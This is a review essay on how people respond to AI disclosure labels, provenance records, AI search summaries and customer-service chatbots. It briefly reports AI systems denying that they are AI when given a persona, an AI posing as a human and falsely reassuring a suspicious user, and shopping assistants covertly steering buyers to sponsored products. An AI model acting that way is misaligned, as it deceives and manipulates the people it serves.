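Readers depend more on the source when the facts are about health. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues showed 1,500 Americans four genuine Instagram messages from the CDC, the main US public health agency, about antibiotics, strep throat, melanoma and hearing loss. Some people saw a badge and a caption attributing the message to AI. Others saw either no mention of AI or an explicit denial that it was used. A final group read all four messages, then learned from a supposed news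 report that the agency had used AI and decided not to disclose it.

Up-front disclosure lowered the messages' credibility by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The messages came from the agency's own professional output, so disclosure made people trust good information less. They also learned less from it. The paper reports a 17% loss, but this is the fall in the *odds* of answering a question correctly. Participants got about 79% of the questions right overall, so the drop is roughly three percentage points, or a quarter of a question out of eight.

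Late revelation did not harm learning, since people had already read the messages, but they rated the CDC half a point less trustworthy than people who had seen the disclosure from the start. The news report contained accusations of both concealment and AI use, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Still, the agency, like individual senders, lost more trust when its AI use was exposed than when it disclosed that use itself.

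### The wider evidence

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a consortium of researchers, combined 60 estimates from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, labels on AI-generated misinformation lowered its credibility modestly on average, but the effect varied widely with the label's design, the medium and the context. In *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, panel members Valenzuela and Herasimenka (2026) write that a badly designed label can have no effect or backfire. They also warn that people increasingly find false AI text more credible than true information, while growing warier of AI images.

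The panel prefers giving people information in advance, such as a short explanation of how AI systems make errors. This lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. But it may only have made people more doubtful of all content, true or false, as Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues found when they showed participants videos about how people can use ChatGPT and Midjourney, an image generator, to make disinformation. Participants called more news false but did not get better at telling true stories from false ones.

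A general warning can lower trust in AI without reducing the influence of a particular falsehood. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 people. A warning made participants trust AI information less overall, but a misleading AI-written article still influenced their reasoning about as much as it did without the warning. Correcting the article's claims reduced its influence, and combining a correction with a warning removed it. However, correcting claims takes far more work than adding a label, because someone has to find out what is true.

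### Would "AI-assisted" work better?

Readers seem to assume that a vague AI label means AI did everything. Long and colleagues recount research by Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrusted headlines marked "AI-generated" largely for this reason. The label no longer reduced trust when the researchers explained that AI had only helped, for instance by making the text clearer.

A single word in a label doesn't appear to tell readers as much. In Long and colleagues' study, "generated by AI" and "edited by AI" lowered credibility by about the same amount. "AI-assisted" is also unclear, since it could describe anything from a spelling check to a complete draft. Gong, Peng and Cui (2026) conclude that ambiguous labels may discourage people from engaging with content. Newsrooms could instead use a graphic to show how journalists and AI shared the work, an approach that *More Human or More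 AI?* (2026) explores.

The reason a publisher gives for using AI can also matter. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-made news images when the publisher said it had used them to protect somebody's privacy than when it cited lower costs. Even so, they trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs. These are all changes in the overall level of trust, and none of them shows that gentler wording helps readers notice errors.

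Stronger wording has a similar limit. Wittenberg and colleagues showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI images. In their first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief in a post's claims by 0.14 standard deviations, and a label calling the image manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label that mentioned both AI and the risk of being misled lowered belief by 0.34. These drops count as improvements only because every post was misleading. Participants said that all the labels, even those that mentioned only AI, helped them at least somewhat to judge whether a post was true.

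Readers would learn more about accuracy from a label that described how the content was checked, such as "a doctor verified this advice". Lin and Zhang propose adding a notice that nobody has independently verified a post, but they did not test it. Such a notice would help readers tell true posts from false ones only if platforms put it on the less reliable posts.

### What unlabelled content gains

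When a platform labels some posts, readers also draw conclusions about the unlabelled ones. Researchers first noticed this with fact-checkers' warnings. If only some false headlines carry a warning, people find the others more believable, as though someone had checked them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews this "implied truth effect" and reports that it persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy to participants.

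When some images carry AI labels, readers may infer that unlabelled ones are genuine. Researchers call this an implied authenticity effect. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) tested for it in Germany with Instagram-style posts in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. Seeing labels on some images made the unlabelled ones seem slightly more authentic. This increase was about one-fifth the size of the drop in perceived authenticity for labelled images. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

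Some gain is reasonable, because if a platform labels any AI images at all, an image without a label is a little more likely to be real. Bayes' rule even gives the right proportion. A well-informed reader's average confidence across all posts should not change merely because labels appear, so the gains must balance the losses:

*gain* × share of posts without a label = *loss* × share of posts with a label

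A gain one-fifth the size of the loss is therefore right if about one post in six carries a label. If labels are rarer than that, the same gain is too large. (This treats ratings of authenticity as if they were probabilities, which is only roughly true.)

How much a missing label is worth depends on how many AI images the platform catches. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, most of them about subjects such as war, floods and elections. The platforms had labelled only 33% of the deepfakes, meaning realistic AI or manipulated images and videos that a viewer could take for real. Suppose that 20% of the images in a feed are deepfakes, and that the platform labels a third of them and never labels a real image by mistake. Among the unlabelled images, the share of deepfakes is

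(0.20 × 0.67) / (1 − 0.20 × 0.33) ≈ 14%

A missing label should lower a viewer's suspicion that content is AI-generated only from 20% to 14%. If the platform labeled 90% of AI-generated content, that suspicion should fall to about 2%. Viewers rarely know how much of this content their platform labels.

The larger mistake is to assume that a claim is true because the image beside it is authentic. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that labelling AI images made people more likely to believe false claims beside unlabelled images that really were human-made. In a third group, the researchers left the label off some AI images, and participants believed more of the claims beside those images than when every AI image was labelled. People who want to deceive have the most reason to remove a label, so some of the trust that unlabelled images gain goes to deceptive ones.

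Knowing that a collection mixes human and AI writing can change how people read it. In an earlier experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people read Airbnb hosts' profiles that humans had written. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in the host only if they believed the collection included both human and AI profiles. A clinic that marks some replies as AI drafts creates such a mixture, and may lead patients to assume that a doctor wrote the others from scratch.

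### What a provenance record certifies

Platforms often decide what to label by reading provenance records, which document a file's origin and edits. The best known are Content Credentials, which follow a standard from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera, image generator or editing program records information in the file, such as which AI model produced the image, and adds a cryptographic signature that ties this record to that exact file. Anyone with the right software can then check whether the file or the record has changed since.

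A valid record is good evidence of a file's origin if whoever signed it is honest, but it doesn't show that the caption is true. A photograph of a 2019 flood keeps its valid record when somebody posts it as a picture of last week's flood. A viewer who opened the record might notice that the date doesn't match, but one who saw only a small badge on the image would learn only that a camera took it.

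Readers can learn very little from a missing record, because records are easy to lose. A screenshot does not include the record, which surprised some participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' discussion groups. Platforms lose records too. Rijsbosch and colleagues made 17 realistic images and videos with ten AI tools, 15 of which carried some machine-readable sign of their origin, and uploaded them wherever the format allowed. The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads: 14 of 17 on Instagram, 5 of 8 on YouTube, 10 of 17 on TikTok and 7 of 17 on X. When the researchers downloaded the files again, most of the original records were gone, although hidden signals that OpenAI's and Google's own tools can read often survived. A viewer who saves an image from one platform and posts it on another may therefore pass it on without any record.

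Readers tend to infer more from these marks than the records establish. The badges in Long and colleagues' experiment copied the design of Content Credentials, and the ones that mentioned AI made accurate health messages seem less credible. About three-quarters of the people who saw labels in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey wanted them on real platforms. One person in the discussion groups liked labels because "you don't have to question yourself whether something is real or not", but a viewer who sees a badge on a real photograph still has to do most of that questioning.

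Text is harder to track than images because copying a paragraph into an email or chat leaves behind the file's record of where the text came from. A patient who receives a clinic's reply usually has no such record and depends on the clinic to say whether AI drafted the message and whether anyone checked it.

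## How far do people rely on AI summaries they did not ask for?

Someone who searches on Google has more information for judging the AI than the clinic's patient does. The summary above the results has the heading "AI Overview", a warning about mistakes, and links to pages where the searcher can check it. But people's descriptions of their checking differ from their behavior, and it is hard to measure trust from either.

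### What people tell surveys

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford University, has asked people about chatbots they choose to use and, separately, about AI answers that turn up in their search results. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers the chatbots. In that survey, 37% of people trust most news most of the time, but only 20% trust news from AI chatbots. Among chatbot users the figure is 44%, compared with 17% among everyone else. These numbers fit together if users make up about 11% of the sample:

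0.11 × 44% + 0.89 × 17% ≈ 20%

That is close to the 10% who get news from a chatbot in a given week, so "users" probably means people who use chatbots for news. Many of them presumably chose the tool because they already trusted it.

The institute also found that trust and use are much more closely linked for chatbots than for social media, where people often come across news while doing something else. Searchers likewise come across AI summaries while looking for results, so reading one is weak evidence of trusting it.

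The best survey of these unrequested answers is the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), which covered about 2,000 people in each of six countries. In the previous week, 54% had seen an AI answer to one of their searches, and another 19% didn't know whether they had. Only 34% had used a generative AI tool such as ChatGPT in that week. Of those who had seen AI answers to their searches, 50% said they trusted such answers.

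This 50% comes from people who had noticed AI answers, on any subject, whereas the 20% for chatbots concerns news and includes people who have never used a chatbot. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that people trust AI more when they haven't asked for it. The 50% is also a share of people, not a level of confidence, so it doesn't mean that people under-trust a system that is right nine times in ten. Everyone in the survey could be 90% confident in the summaries and still disagree about whether to call that trust.

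Many respondents said they treated AI answers as a first pass and checked other sources on health or politics. A third (33%) said they always or often followed the links, and 28% said they rarely or never did. People who trusted the answers were more likely to say they clicked (46%) than people who distrusted them (20%). The institute suggests that those who trust the answers click to learn more, or that they came to trust the answers by clicking and finding that the sources agreed.

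### What happens when the summary disappears

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, logged the searches and clicks of 1,065 Americans for two weeks, using a browser extension that participants installed in January and February 2026. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. Over 95% of both groups noticed no change or weren't sure.

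The extension could still detect when Google would have shown a summary, which happened on about 42% of searches. This let the researchers compare the same kinds of search with and without a summary.

| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches that ended without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
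| Clicks per search, summary lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search where Google offered no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

These are clicks on ordinary results and links, not on advertisements. The extension changed nothing on the searches in the bottom row, and the two groups behaved alike there, so the summaries almost certainly caused the difference in the top row. The effect came entirely from summaries at the top of the page, but Google decides where to put them, so searches that get a summary lower down may differ in kind.

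Even without a summary, 54 of every 100 of these searches ended with no click. The summaries account for another 18, which is about two-fifths of the 46 searches in which people would otherwise have clicked on something.

After two weeks, both groups gave nearly identical ratings for satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and how easily they found things. Agarwal and Sen conclude that the summaries take visitors away from websites without a measurable benefit to searchers. That may be too strong, because the survey could easily miss a few seconds saved per search. Satisfaction ratings also don't show whether people got the right answer.

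### Why people stop clicking

A search log doesn't show whether someone who didn't click a link trusted the summary, was in a hurry, wasn't interested, recognised the forgotten name they were looking for, or gave up in irritation.

Agarwal and Sen asked participants beforehand how much they trusted AI-generated information online. The summaries cut clicks by about 0.27 per search among people who rated their trust at 4 or 5 out of 5, and by about 0.19 among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. If trust were the main reason for not clicking, the summaries should have had a much larger effect on people who trusted AI. Some people evidently rely on summaries without much trust in AI, although the less trusting group includes those who gave a neutral 3. Comfort with AI tools made a clearer difference. The summaries cut clicks by about 0.28 among people who were comfortable with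 such tools and by about 0.15 among the others, which fits habit and convenience at least as well as trust.

The same figures contradict what people told the Reuters Institute. When Google showed a summary, participants who trusted AI information clicked about 0.10 fewer times per search than those who trusted it less. When the summary was hidden, the difference almost vanished. The two studies measured slightly different things, since the survey asked about links in the summary and the experiment counted clicks anywhere on the page. Still, people who trust AI answers seem to overestimate how often they click through.

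For the remaining 295 participants, the extension redirected every search to AI Mode, Google's chatbot version of search. They clicked only 0.36 times per search, against 0.52 for people using Google as usual, and were much less satisfied. Many dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get around the redirection. The dropouts make exact comparisons unreliable, but a company would have been wrong to take the lower click rate as a sign of approval.

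### How often are the summaries right?

Not clicking does harm only if the summary is wrong, or worse than what the searcher would have found instead. The best-known test of accuracy was run by Oumi, a start-up that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check other models' claims. At the request of The New York Times, it ran 4,326 searches using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions. The summaries were correct 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% of the time in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3.

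Meanwhile the links became less useful for checking. The share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. The Times's article, also published in the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, gives the example of Bob Marley's house in Jamaica. Google's summary gave 1987 as the year the house became a museum, but the correct year was 1986. Of the three linked pages, one gave no date, one was vague and the third, on Wikipedia, gave both years, so a searcher who opened all three might still not have known which was right.

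A Google spokesperson told The Deep View (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026) that the test "uses one AI to grade another on an old benchmark" full of errors, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. Oumi did use AI models as judges, and checked only a small sample of their verdicts by hand. Oumi replied to the complaint about errors that Gemini models score within about three percentage points of their original results on a corrected version of the questions made by Google.

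The complaint about unrealistic questions is stronger. SimpleQA consists of questions that at least one AI model had failed, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. Ordinary searches are probably easier, so accuracy on them may be higher than 91%. But Oumi marked only the answer to the question, not the other facts in the summary, and medical advice can be dangerously incomplete in a way that a single date can't. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) mentions an audit in which the vast majority of summaries about baby care and pregnancy left out basic medical safeguards.

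A larger audit makes the problem with the links look milder. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and split the resulting summaries into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages failed to support 11% of them, compared with about a third of claims in Oumi's test. Oumi compared each claim with the fragments of text that Google's links pointed to, while Xu and his co-authors used the whole page, and the searches were very different too. The unit of counting also matters. With about 13 claims per summary, even an 11% failure rate would leave nearly four summaries in five with at least one unsupported claim if the failures fell at random:

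1 − 0.89¹³ ≈ 78%

An unsupported claim may still be true. Most of the unsupported claims in the audit (7.0% of all claims) made points that the cited pages did not address. The pages contradicted another 2.7%.

Neither study examined whether people would have done better with ordinary results, an omission that The Decoder also notes. The audit comes closest, because it compares the credibility of the sources. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in the summaries averaged 0.73 for credibility, and the sites on the first page of results averaged 0.61. But a credible site can be wrong on a particular point, a summary can misstate what it says, and only about half of the first-page links had a score.

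AI summaries could lead people to more wrong answers or fewer, depending on how accurate the pages they would have opened are. Suppose the summary is right 91% of the time in the 18 searches in 100 in which people stop clicking. If the page they would have opened is right 95% of the time (an invented figure), summaries cause about 0.7 extra wrong answers per 100 searches. If the page is right only 80% of the time, they prevent about two. This estimate leaves out people who would not have clicked anyway. Without the summary, they would see only a few lines of text under each link.

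### Do the summaries change what people think?

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 2,004 people viewed mock search results pages about publicly debated health issues. Some pages had an AI summary that stressed the benefits, some had one that stressed the harms, and some had none. Compared with people who saw no summary, readers of the favourable one had attitudes about 0.25 standard deviations more positive, and readers of the unfavourable one about 0.27 more negative, a gap of roughly half a standard deviation between the two groups. Only the summaries that stressed harms clearly changed what people intended to do or which policies they supported.

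People can be influenced in this way without being gullible. Somebody who knows little about a subject should move towards a competent summary of it, and the researchers did not measure whether the resulting opinions were more or less accurate. The effect of position gives more reason to suspect gullibility. A summary about harms shifted attitudes by a further 0.17 standard deviations when it appeared at the top of the page instead of the middle, although its position had no bearing on whether it was true. But fewer people may have read the summary in the middle, which could explain the difference.

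People may also misjudge how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with an AI summary of customer reviews and a few of the reviews themselves. They made positive and negative versions of every summary by reversing its judgments, so that "easy to use" became "difficult to use". Participants rated each product on a five-point scale before and after reading each source.

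A summary moved opinions towards its conclusion by about 0.89 points if people read it before the reviews, and by 0.39 if they read it afterwards. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful, even though the summary sometimes moved them more. When the two disagreed, the reviews had the greater effect. This is reassuring for shoppers who read both, but searchers who read only the summary don't get that correction.

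### A false report under the BBC's name

In December 2024, Apple's AI software combined several BBC News alerts on iPhones into a single notification. It included a false claim that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this, but the notification appeared under its name, with only a small symbol to show that software had condensed the alerts. The BBC complained. Apple's software also shortened a New York Times alert about an arrest warrant for Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, to "Netanyahu arrested". Apple suspended the summaries for news apps in January 2025.

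A reader could have judged the BBC's reliability perfectly and still ended up with a false belief, because the BBC's record was no guide to text that Apple's software had written. Telling such readers to trust the news less would be bad advice, since they would also trust the accurate alert behind the summary less. They needed to know who had written the sentence. These readers had some control because Apple's AI features were optional, but the BBC had not chosen the software and its reputation was at risk.

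Search summaries can also draw on a publisher's authority by linking a claim to one of its pages. In Xu and colleagues' audit of trending searches, the cited pages contradicted 2.7% of claims, or about one claim for every three summaries. A reader who sees a link to a respected newspaper but doesn't open it may think the newspaper reported the opposite of what it published.

### When is it a mistake not to check?

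Low click rates can be consistent with well-calibrated trust. Suppose that 9% of summaries are wrong, and that opening a link takes 30 seconds and always settles the matter. Checking is then worth the time only if acting on a wrong answer would cost more than

30 seconds / 0.09 ≈ 333 seconds

or about five and a half minutes. If the links settle the matter only half the time, the figure doubles to 11 minutes. Hardly anyone loses that much by misdating a museum, so most people who skip the links on such a question are behaving sensibly. Someone looking up a drug dose could lose far more.

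Calibrated searchers would therefore click more often when the stakes are high, and discerning ones when the summary is wrong. Sometimes the page itself gives them a reason to doubt the summary. The Times describes a man in Toronto who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. He read in the summary that there were no credible reports of Hogan's death, directly above a headline about it. He noticed the contradiction, but nobody knows how often searchers do. Agarwal and Sen plan to break their results down by type of search, which would help show whether people click more when the stakes are high. To measure discernment, somebody would also have to check the summaries that participants saw and compare how often they clicked when the summary was right and when it was wrong.

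So far, the browsing data show that people rely on search summaries and the attitude experiments show that the summaries influence them, but neither shows that people trust the summaries more than they should. The evidence for miscalibrated trust is narrower and concerns the cues people use to decide what to trust. An MIT experiment on search design found that links raised trust even when the links were wrong, and in Oumi's test more than half of the correct answers came with links that did not fully support them.

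## How do people judge AI-run services they cannot avoid?

Airline callers usually have to talk to whatever answers the phone, unlike searchers, who can scroll past an AI summary they distrust. A large hiring experiment gives some idea of how many people go along with an AI agent when they would prefer a person. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that received about 70,000 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent that identified itself as AI, or a choice between the two.

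Of the applicants who could choose, 22% chose a human. Of those who were given only the AI, 5% ended the interview because they were unwilling to talk to it. Random assignment should make the groups alike, so about 17% of the AI-only group probably completed an interview they would rather have had with a person. This figure is rough because others may have dropped out earlier. A firm that looked only at the 5% would have missed most of the people who wanted a human.

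Even when people are free to choose, they may pick an AI for reasons other than trust. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes later work on the same experiment. The researchers assume that applicants choose the interviewer with whom they expect to look stronger. An applicant who freezes in front of strangers might choose the AI without thinking it a better judge.

### What a customer's reaction reveals

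A customer who reaches an AI agent can do four things, and each has several possible explanations.

| | Possible reasons | What would help to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with the agent | Trust, haste, no alternative | Whether the customer would bet on the answer |
| Check the answer | Doubt, or a lot of money at stake | Whether customers check wrong answers more often than right ones |
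| Ask for a human | Distrust, a complicated case, dislike of being passed on | Whether they would also try to skip a human receptionist |
| Leave | Distrust, lost interest, a technical fault | Whether as many people leave when a human answers |

Checking is the most informative of the four because only checking can show discernment while the customer still depends on the service. Leaving is especially hard to interpret. In an experiment in *Better Together* (2025), a study of AI-assisted recruitment, the researchers invited all 4,323 applicants for four jobs to an AI interview, and 1,108 completed it. The others may have objected to the AI, but they may also have been unwilling to spend the 30 to 40 minutes it took, or not have wanted the job very much.

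People can also lose a lot by leaving a service. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, point out that people who need unemployment benefit can't choose whether a person or a program assesses their claim, only whether to apply.

### What customers say about company chatbots

Gartner (2026), a firm that advises companies on technology, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026. Only 27% said they would be willing to try a chatbot again after a bad experience. While 49% said they would have used a chatbot in their latest contact with a company if it had offered one, only 7% had used one. Gartner attributes this gap to past disappointments. Some of the gap must exist because customers had no chatbot to use, since the question concerned companies that did not offer one.

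Gartner found that customers were about three times as likely to use an outside tool such as ChatGPT for a service problem as the company's own chatbot, so they don't seem to be avoiding AI in general. It also found that use of company chatbots has not measurably changed since 2022. Gartner reports that half of customers said companies' use of generative AI made dealing with them easier, yet 87% called access to a human essential. When Gartner asked unwilling customers what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a person.

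Whether customers trust chatbots too little depends on how good the chatbots are. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent service contact. By respondents' recollection, chatbots resolved 34–42% of requests and human agents resolved 79–87%. The chatbots answered much faster. If these figures are roughly right, a customer who expects little from a company's chatbot is well calibrated. However, people may remember failures better than successes, and newer AI agents may do better.

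A low success rate still doesn't make a chatbot useless. Let *t* be the minutes a customer spends with the chatbot, *W* the wait for a human, and *s* the chance that the chatbot solves the problem. Trying the chatbot first takes *t* + (1 − *s*) × *W* minutes on average, against *W* for going straight to the queue, so the chatbot saves time if

*s* > *t* / *W*

If the queue takes ten minutes and the chat takes two, a chatbot is worth trying if it succeeds more than 20% of the time. If the chat takes five minutes, the chatbot has to succeed more than half the time.

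Kagan and colleagues gave people choices of this kind and made them actually wait. Participants chose the two-stage route less often than the time saved would justify, even when nothing identified the first stage as a chatbot. They disliked the uncertainty and the prospect of a transfer. In preliminary tests that changed only the label, calling the server a chatbot made no detectable difference. But the label did put more people off when the process had two stages and the waits were long. Callers who demand a human agent may therefore be objecting to the transfer process rather than to the chatbot.

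### Does it matter if callers know it is a machine?

The best-known experiment on this question, *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo et al., 2019), is now mostly of historical interest. It studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls offering to renew a loan. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves sold as well as proficient workers, but purchases fell by more than 79.7% when the chatbot disclosed at the start that it was a chatbot. Customers who were told this became curt and thought the caller knew less. The calls followed a rigid script, and customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly.

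Later field studies found more mixed results. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) had a voice chatbot phone 11,000 truck drivers on a Chinese freight platform. Disclosing at the start that the caller was a chatbot made drivers about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words such as "um" made them 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to say they would accept an order. The fillers helped even when the chatbot disclosed what it was. But filler words are no evidence that the job pays what the caller says, so drivers who trusted the chatbot more because of them were using an irrelevant cue.

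In the job interviews, where the AI always identified itself, applicants rated the experience much like a human interview, except that it felt less natural. Tannenbaum (2026) reports in *Selling in the Wild* that, on 20 websites, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with an openly disclosed AI sales agent bought something or took a similar step, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. The company that sells the agent ran the trial, and the comparison leaves out visitors who saw that the chat was with an AI and never started one.

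The results may differ partly because the people on the calls wanted different things. People can easily decline a loan they didn't ask for, and hearing the word "chatbot" gives them an excuse to hang up. A job applicant wants the job that the conversation could lead to. Declining a loan may be a good decision, so a fall in sales doesn't prove that customers trusted the chatbot too little. None of these experiments varied whether the machine's statements were true, so none could measure discernment.

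In text chats, telling people that they are talking to AI may add little. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested labels in conversations about public policy. Of the participants who saw no label, 98% still knew they had talked to a chatbot, and 29.5% remembered a label that had not been there. But telling participants that the chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive. Shoppers seem not to know when AI is trying to persuade them. In two experiments with 2,012 people, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), AI shopping assistants steered buyers towards sponsored products, mostly without their noticing. Labels like those on existing shopping sites did not solve the problem. These shoppers put too much trust in the assistant's impartiality, whatever they thought of its accuracy.

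A caller who is unsure can ask, "Are you a real person?", but can't rely on the answer. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) found that models admitted to being AI less often when their instructions included a longer description of a character to play, even if the instructions said nothing about how to answer that question. Callers never see these instructions. Suppose that humans always say they are human and AI agents claim to be human half the time (an invented figure). A caller who starts at 50% should still put the chance of AI at

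(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 33%

after a denial. People may drop their suspicions much faster than that. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people exchanged messages for a week with an AI that posed as a person. One participant became suspicious and asked about AI, but accepted a false reassurance.

### How one failure spreads

When a chatbot fails, customers may distrust the person who helps them next. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises a year-long experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 conversations. Some agents received AI suggestions for their replies and answered 22% faster. Customers whom a chatbot had just failed suspected that these fast replies came from another chatbot, and their mood improved when the human took longer. They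 were partly right, since AI had suggested some of the words, but a slow reply is no more likely to be correct.

When one AI system fails, people can also come to distrust unrelated ones. In 13 studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues told people about a mistake by an algorithm or a human official, for example in allocating benefits. People were more likely to expect the same mistake from another algorithm than from another official, because they saw algorithms as more alike. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in four experiments and linked it to a belief that AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes.

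People don't always blame the AI when a service fails, though. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) asked people to judge a technician who worked with AI support. Participants trusted the technician less after a failure, but the 219 who judged AI-supported work did not measurably lower their trust in the AI. People may blame whoever they think made the mistake, and customers often can't see whether it was the person or the AI.

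Whether a failure should count against other systems depends on its cause. Longoni and colleagues note that government agencies buy from different contractors or build their own software, so an error at one agency is weak evidence about the systems at another. If two airlines use the same underlying model, a failure to understand accents probably affects both. If an AI agent quotes an outdated refund rule because the airline never updated its files, the mistake is better evidence about the airline than about AI.

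The longest record of how AI service affects a company afterwards comes from debt collection. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, used data from a Chinese lender between 2021 and 2023, when its AI callers had obviously synthetic voices. The lender randomly assigned some late borrowers to AI calls for the first few days and others to human calls, and humans took over all cases on the sixth day. In the first call they answered, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise payment to an AI than to a human. A year later, the lender had recovered slightly less from the AI group. Those borrowers were also one to two percentage points more likely to be late with each of the next 12 payments, whereas the effect of a poor human caller faded within days.

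Choi and colleagues attribute the later missed payments to lasting alienation from the company, but there is another possible reason. The lender generally kept borrowers in the same group, so someone who had dealt with the AI could expect it to call again. If people feel less bad about breaking a promise to a machine, these borrowers may have found paying late less unpleasant, even if they trusted the lender as much as before.

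### When is one mistake enough?

A customer's few experiences can be combined with earlier expectations using what statisticians call the beta-binomial model. It treats an expectation as if it came from a number of imagined past cases. If *a* of those cases went well and *b* went badly, then after *n* real contacts, of which *k* went well, the customer should expect a success rate of

(*a* + *k*) / (*a* + *b* + *n*)

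Suppose two customers both expect an airline's AI agent to solve 80% of their problems. One has heard a lot about the agent, and her expectation carries as much weight as ten cases (*a* = 8, *b* = 2). The other is guessing from the agent's friendly greeting, and his expectation carries as much weight as two cases (*a* = 1.6, *b* = 0.4).

| What happens | Expectation worth ten cases | Expectation worth two cases |
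|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 80% |
| One failure | 73% | 53% |
| One failure, one success | 75% | 65% |
| Two failures | 67% | 40% |

If chatting with the agent takes five minutes and waiting for a human takes ten, the agent is worth trying only if it succeeds more than half the time. The second customer should therefore try the agent again after one failure but go straight to a human after two. The first customer should keep trying longer. Most bystanders are more like the second customer, because they know little about each system.

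Giving up after one failure can still be sensible. If the bad experience lasted half an hour, another attempt looks likely to take much more time. If a wrong answer could cost the customer a refund, they might need to be 95% sure the answer will be right, and neither customer was that sure to begin with. Gartner's 27% can't show whether people give up too soon, because the survey results don't include how bad their experiences were.

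The model also treats each contact as independent, but software repeats its mistakes. If the agent misstates the refund rule, it will probably misstate it to everyone until somebody corrects it. The customer should stop believing the agent about refunds, but their trust in what it says about baggage should fall much less.

In the laboratory, people react to mistakes less than they should by this arithmetic. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 people work with a simulated AI on grammar, travel plans and questions about images. Participants changed their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as they should have under Bayes' rule. At that rate, the second customer would go from 80% to about 67% after one failure, instead of to 53%. Participants also carried their opinions from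 one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. When their estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task, their starting estimate for the next was three to four points higher.

People conclude too much when AI fails at something humans find easy, according to a paper's abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). For example, an agent that mishears a booking number three times may seem hopeless, but it may still give the correct refund rule once it has the number.

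### When AI helps decide about a person

Job applicants, borrowers and benefit claimants face a further difficulty, because the system helps somebody else reach a decision about them. In interviews by Vereschak and colleagues, trust in the AI depended more on the people around it than on its technical features. Their review of earlier research suggests that the two sides ask for different explanations because whoever uses the system may want to know how much money its advice will save, while the person affected wants to know whether it is biased against people like them. People who depend on a system may also trust it too much. The review cites work by Ramesh and others in which people did so with financial decisions because they saw AI as a higher authority.

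The job-interview experiment shows how much more an operator can know than an applicant. An applicant might reasonably ask the questions below, and the answers come from Jabarian and Henkel's data.

| Applicant's question | What the firm can learn from its records |
|---|---|
| Does a person make the decision? | Yes, a recruiter does, and the firm told applicants so |
| Will talking to the AI hurt my chances? | On average, no: 9.73% received an offer after assignment to the AI and 8.70% after assignment to a human |
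| How much will the interview count? | After AI interviews, recruiters gave the interview score less weight and the language test more |
| Does choosing the AI say anything about me? | Applicants who chose it had lower test scores on average |
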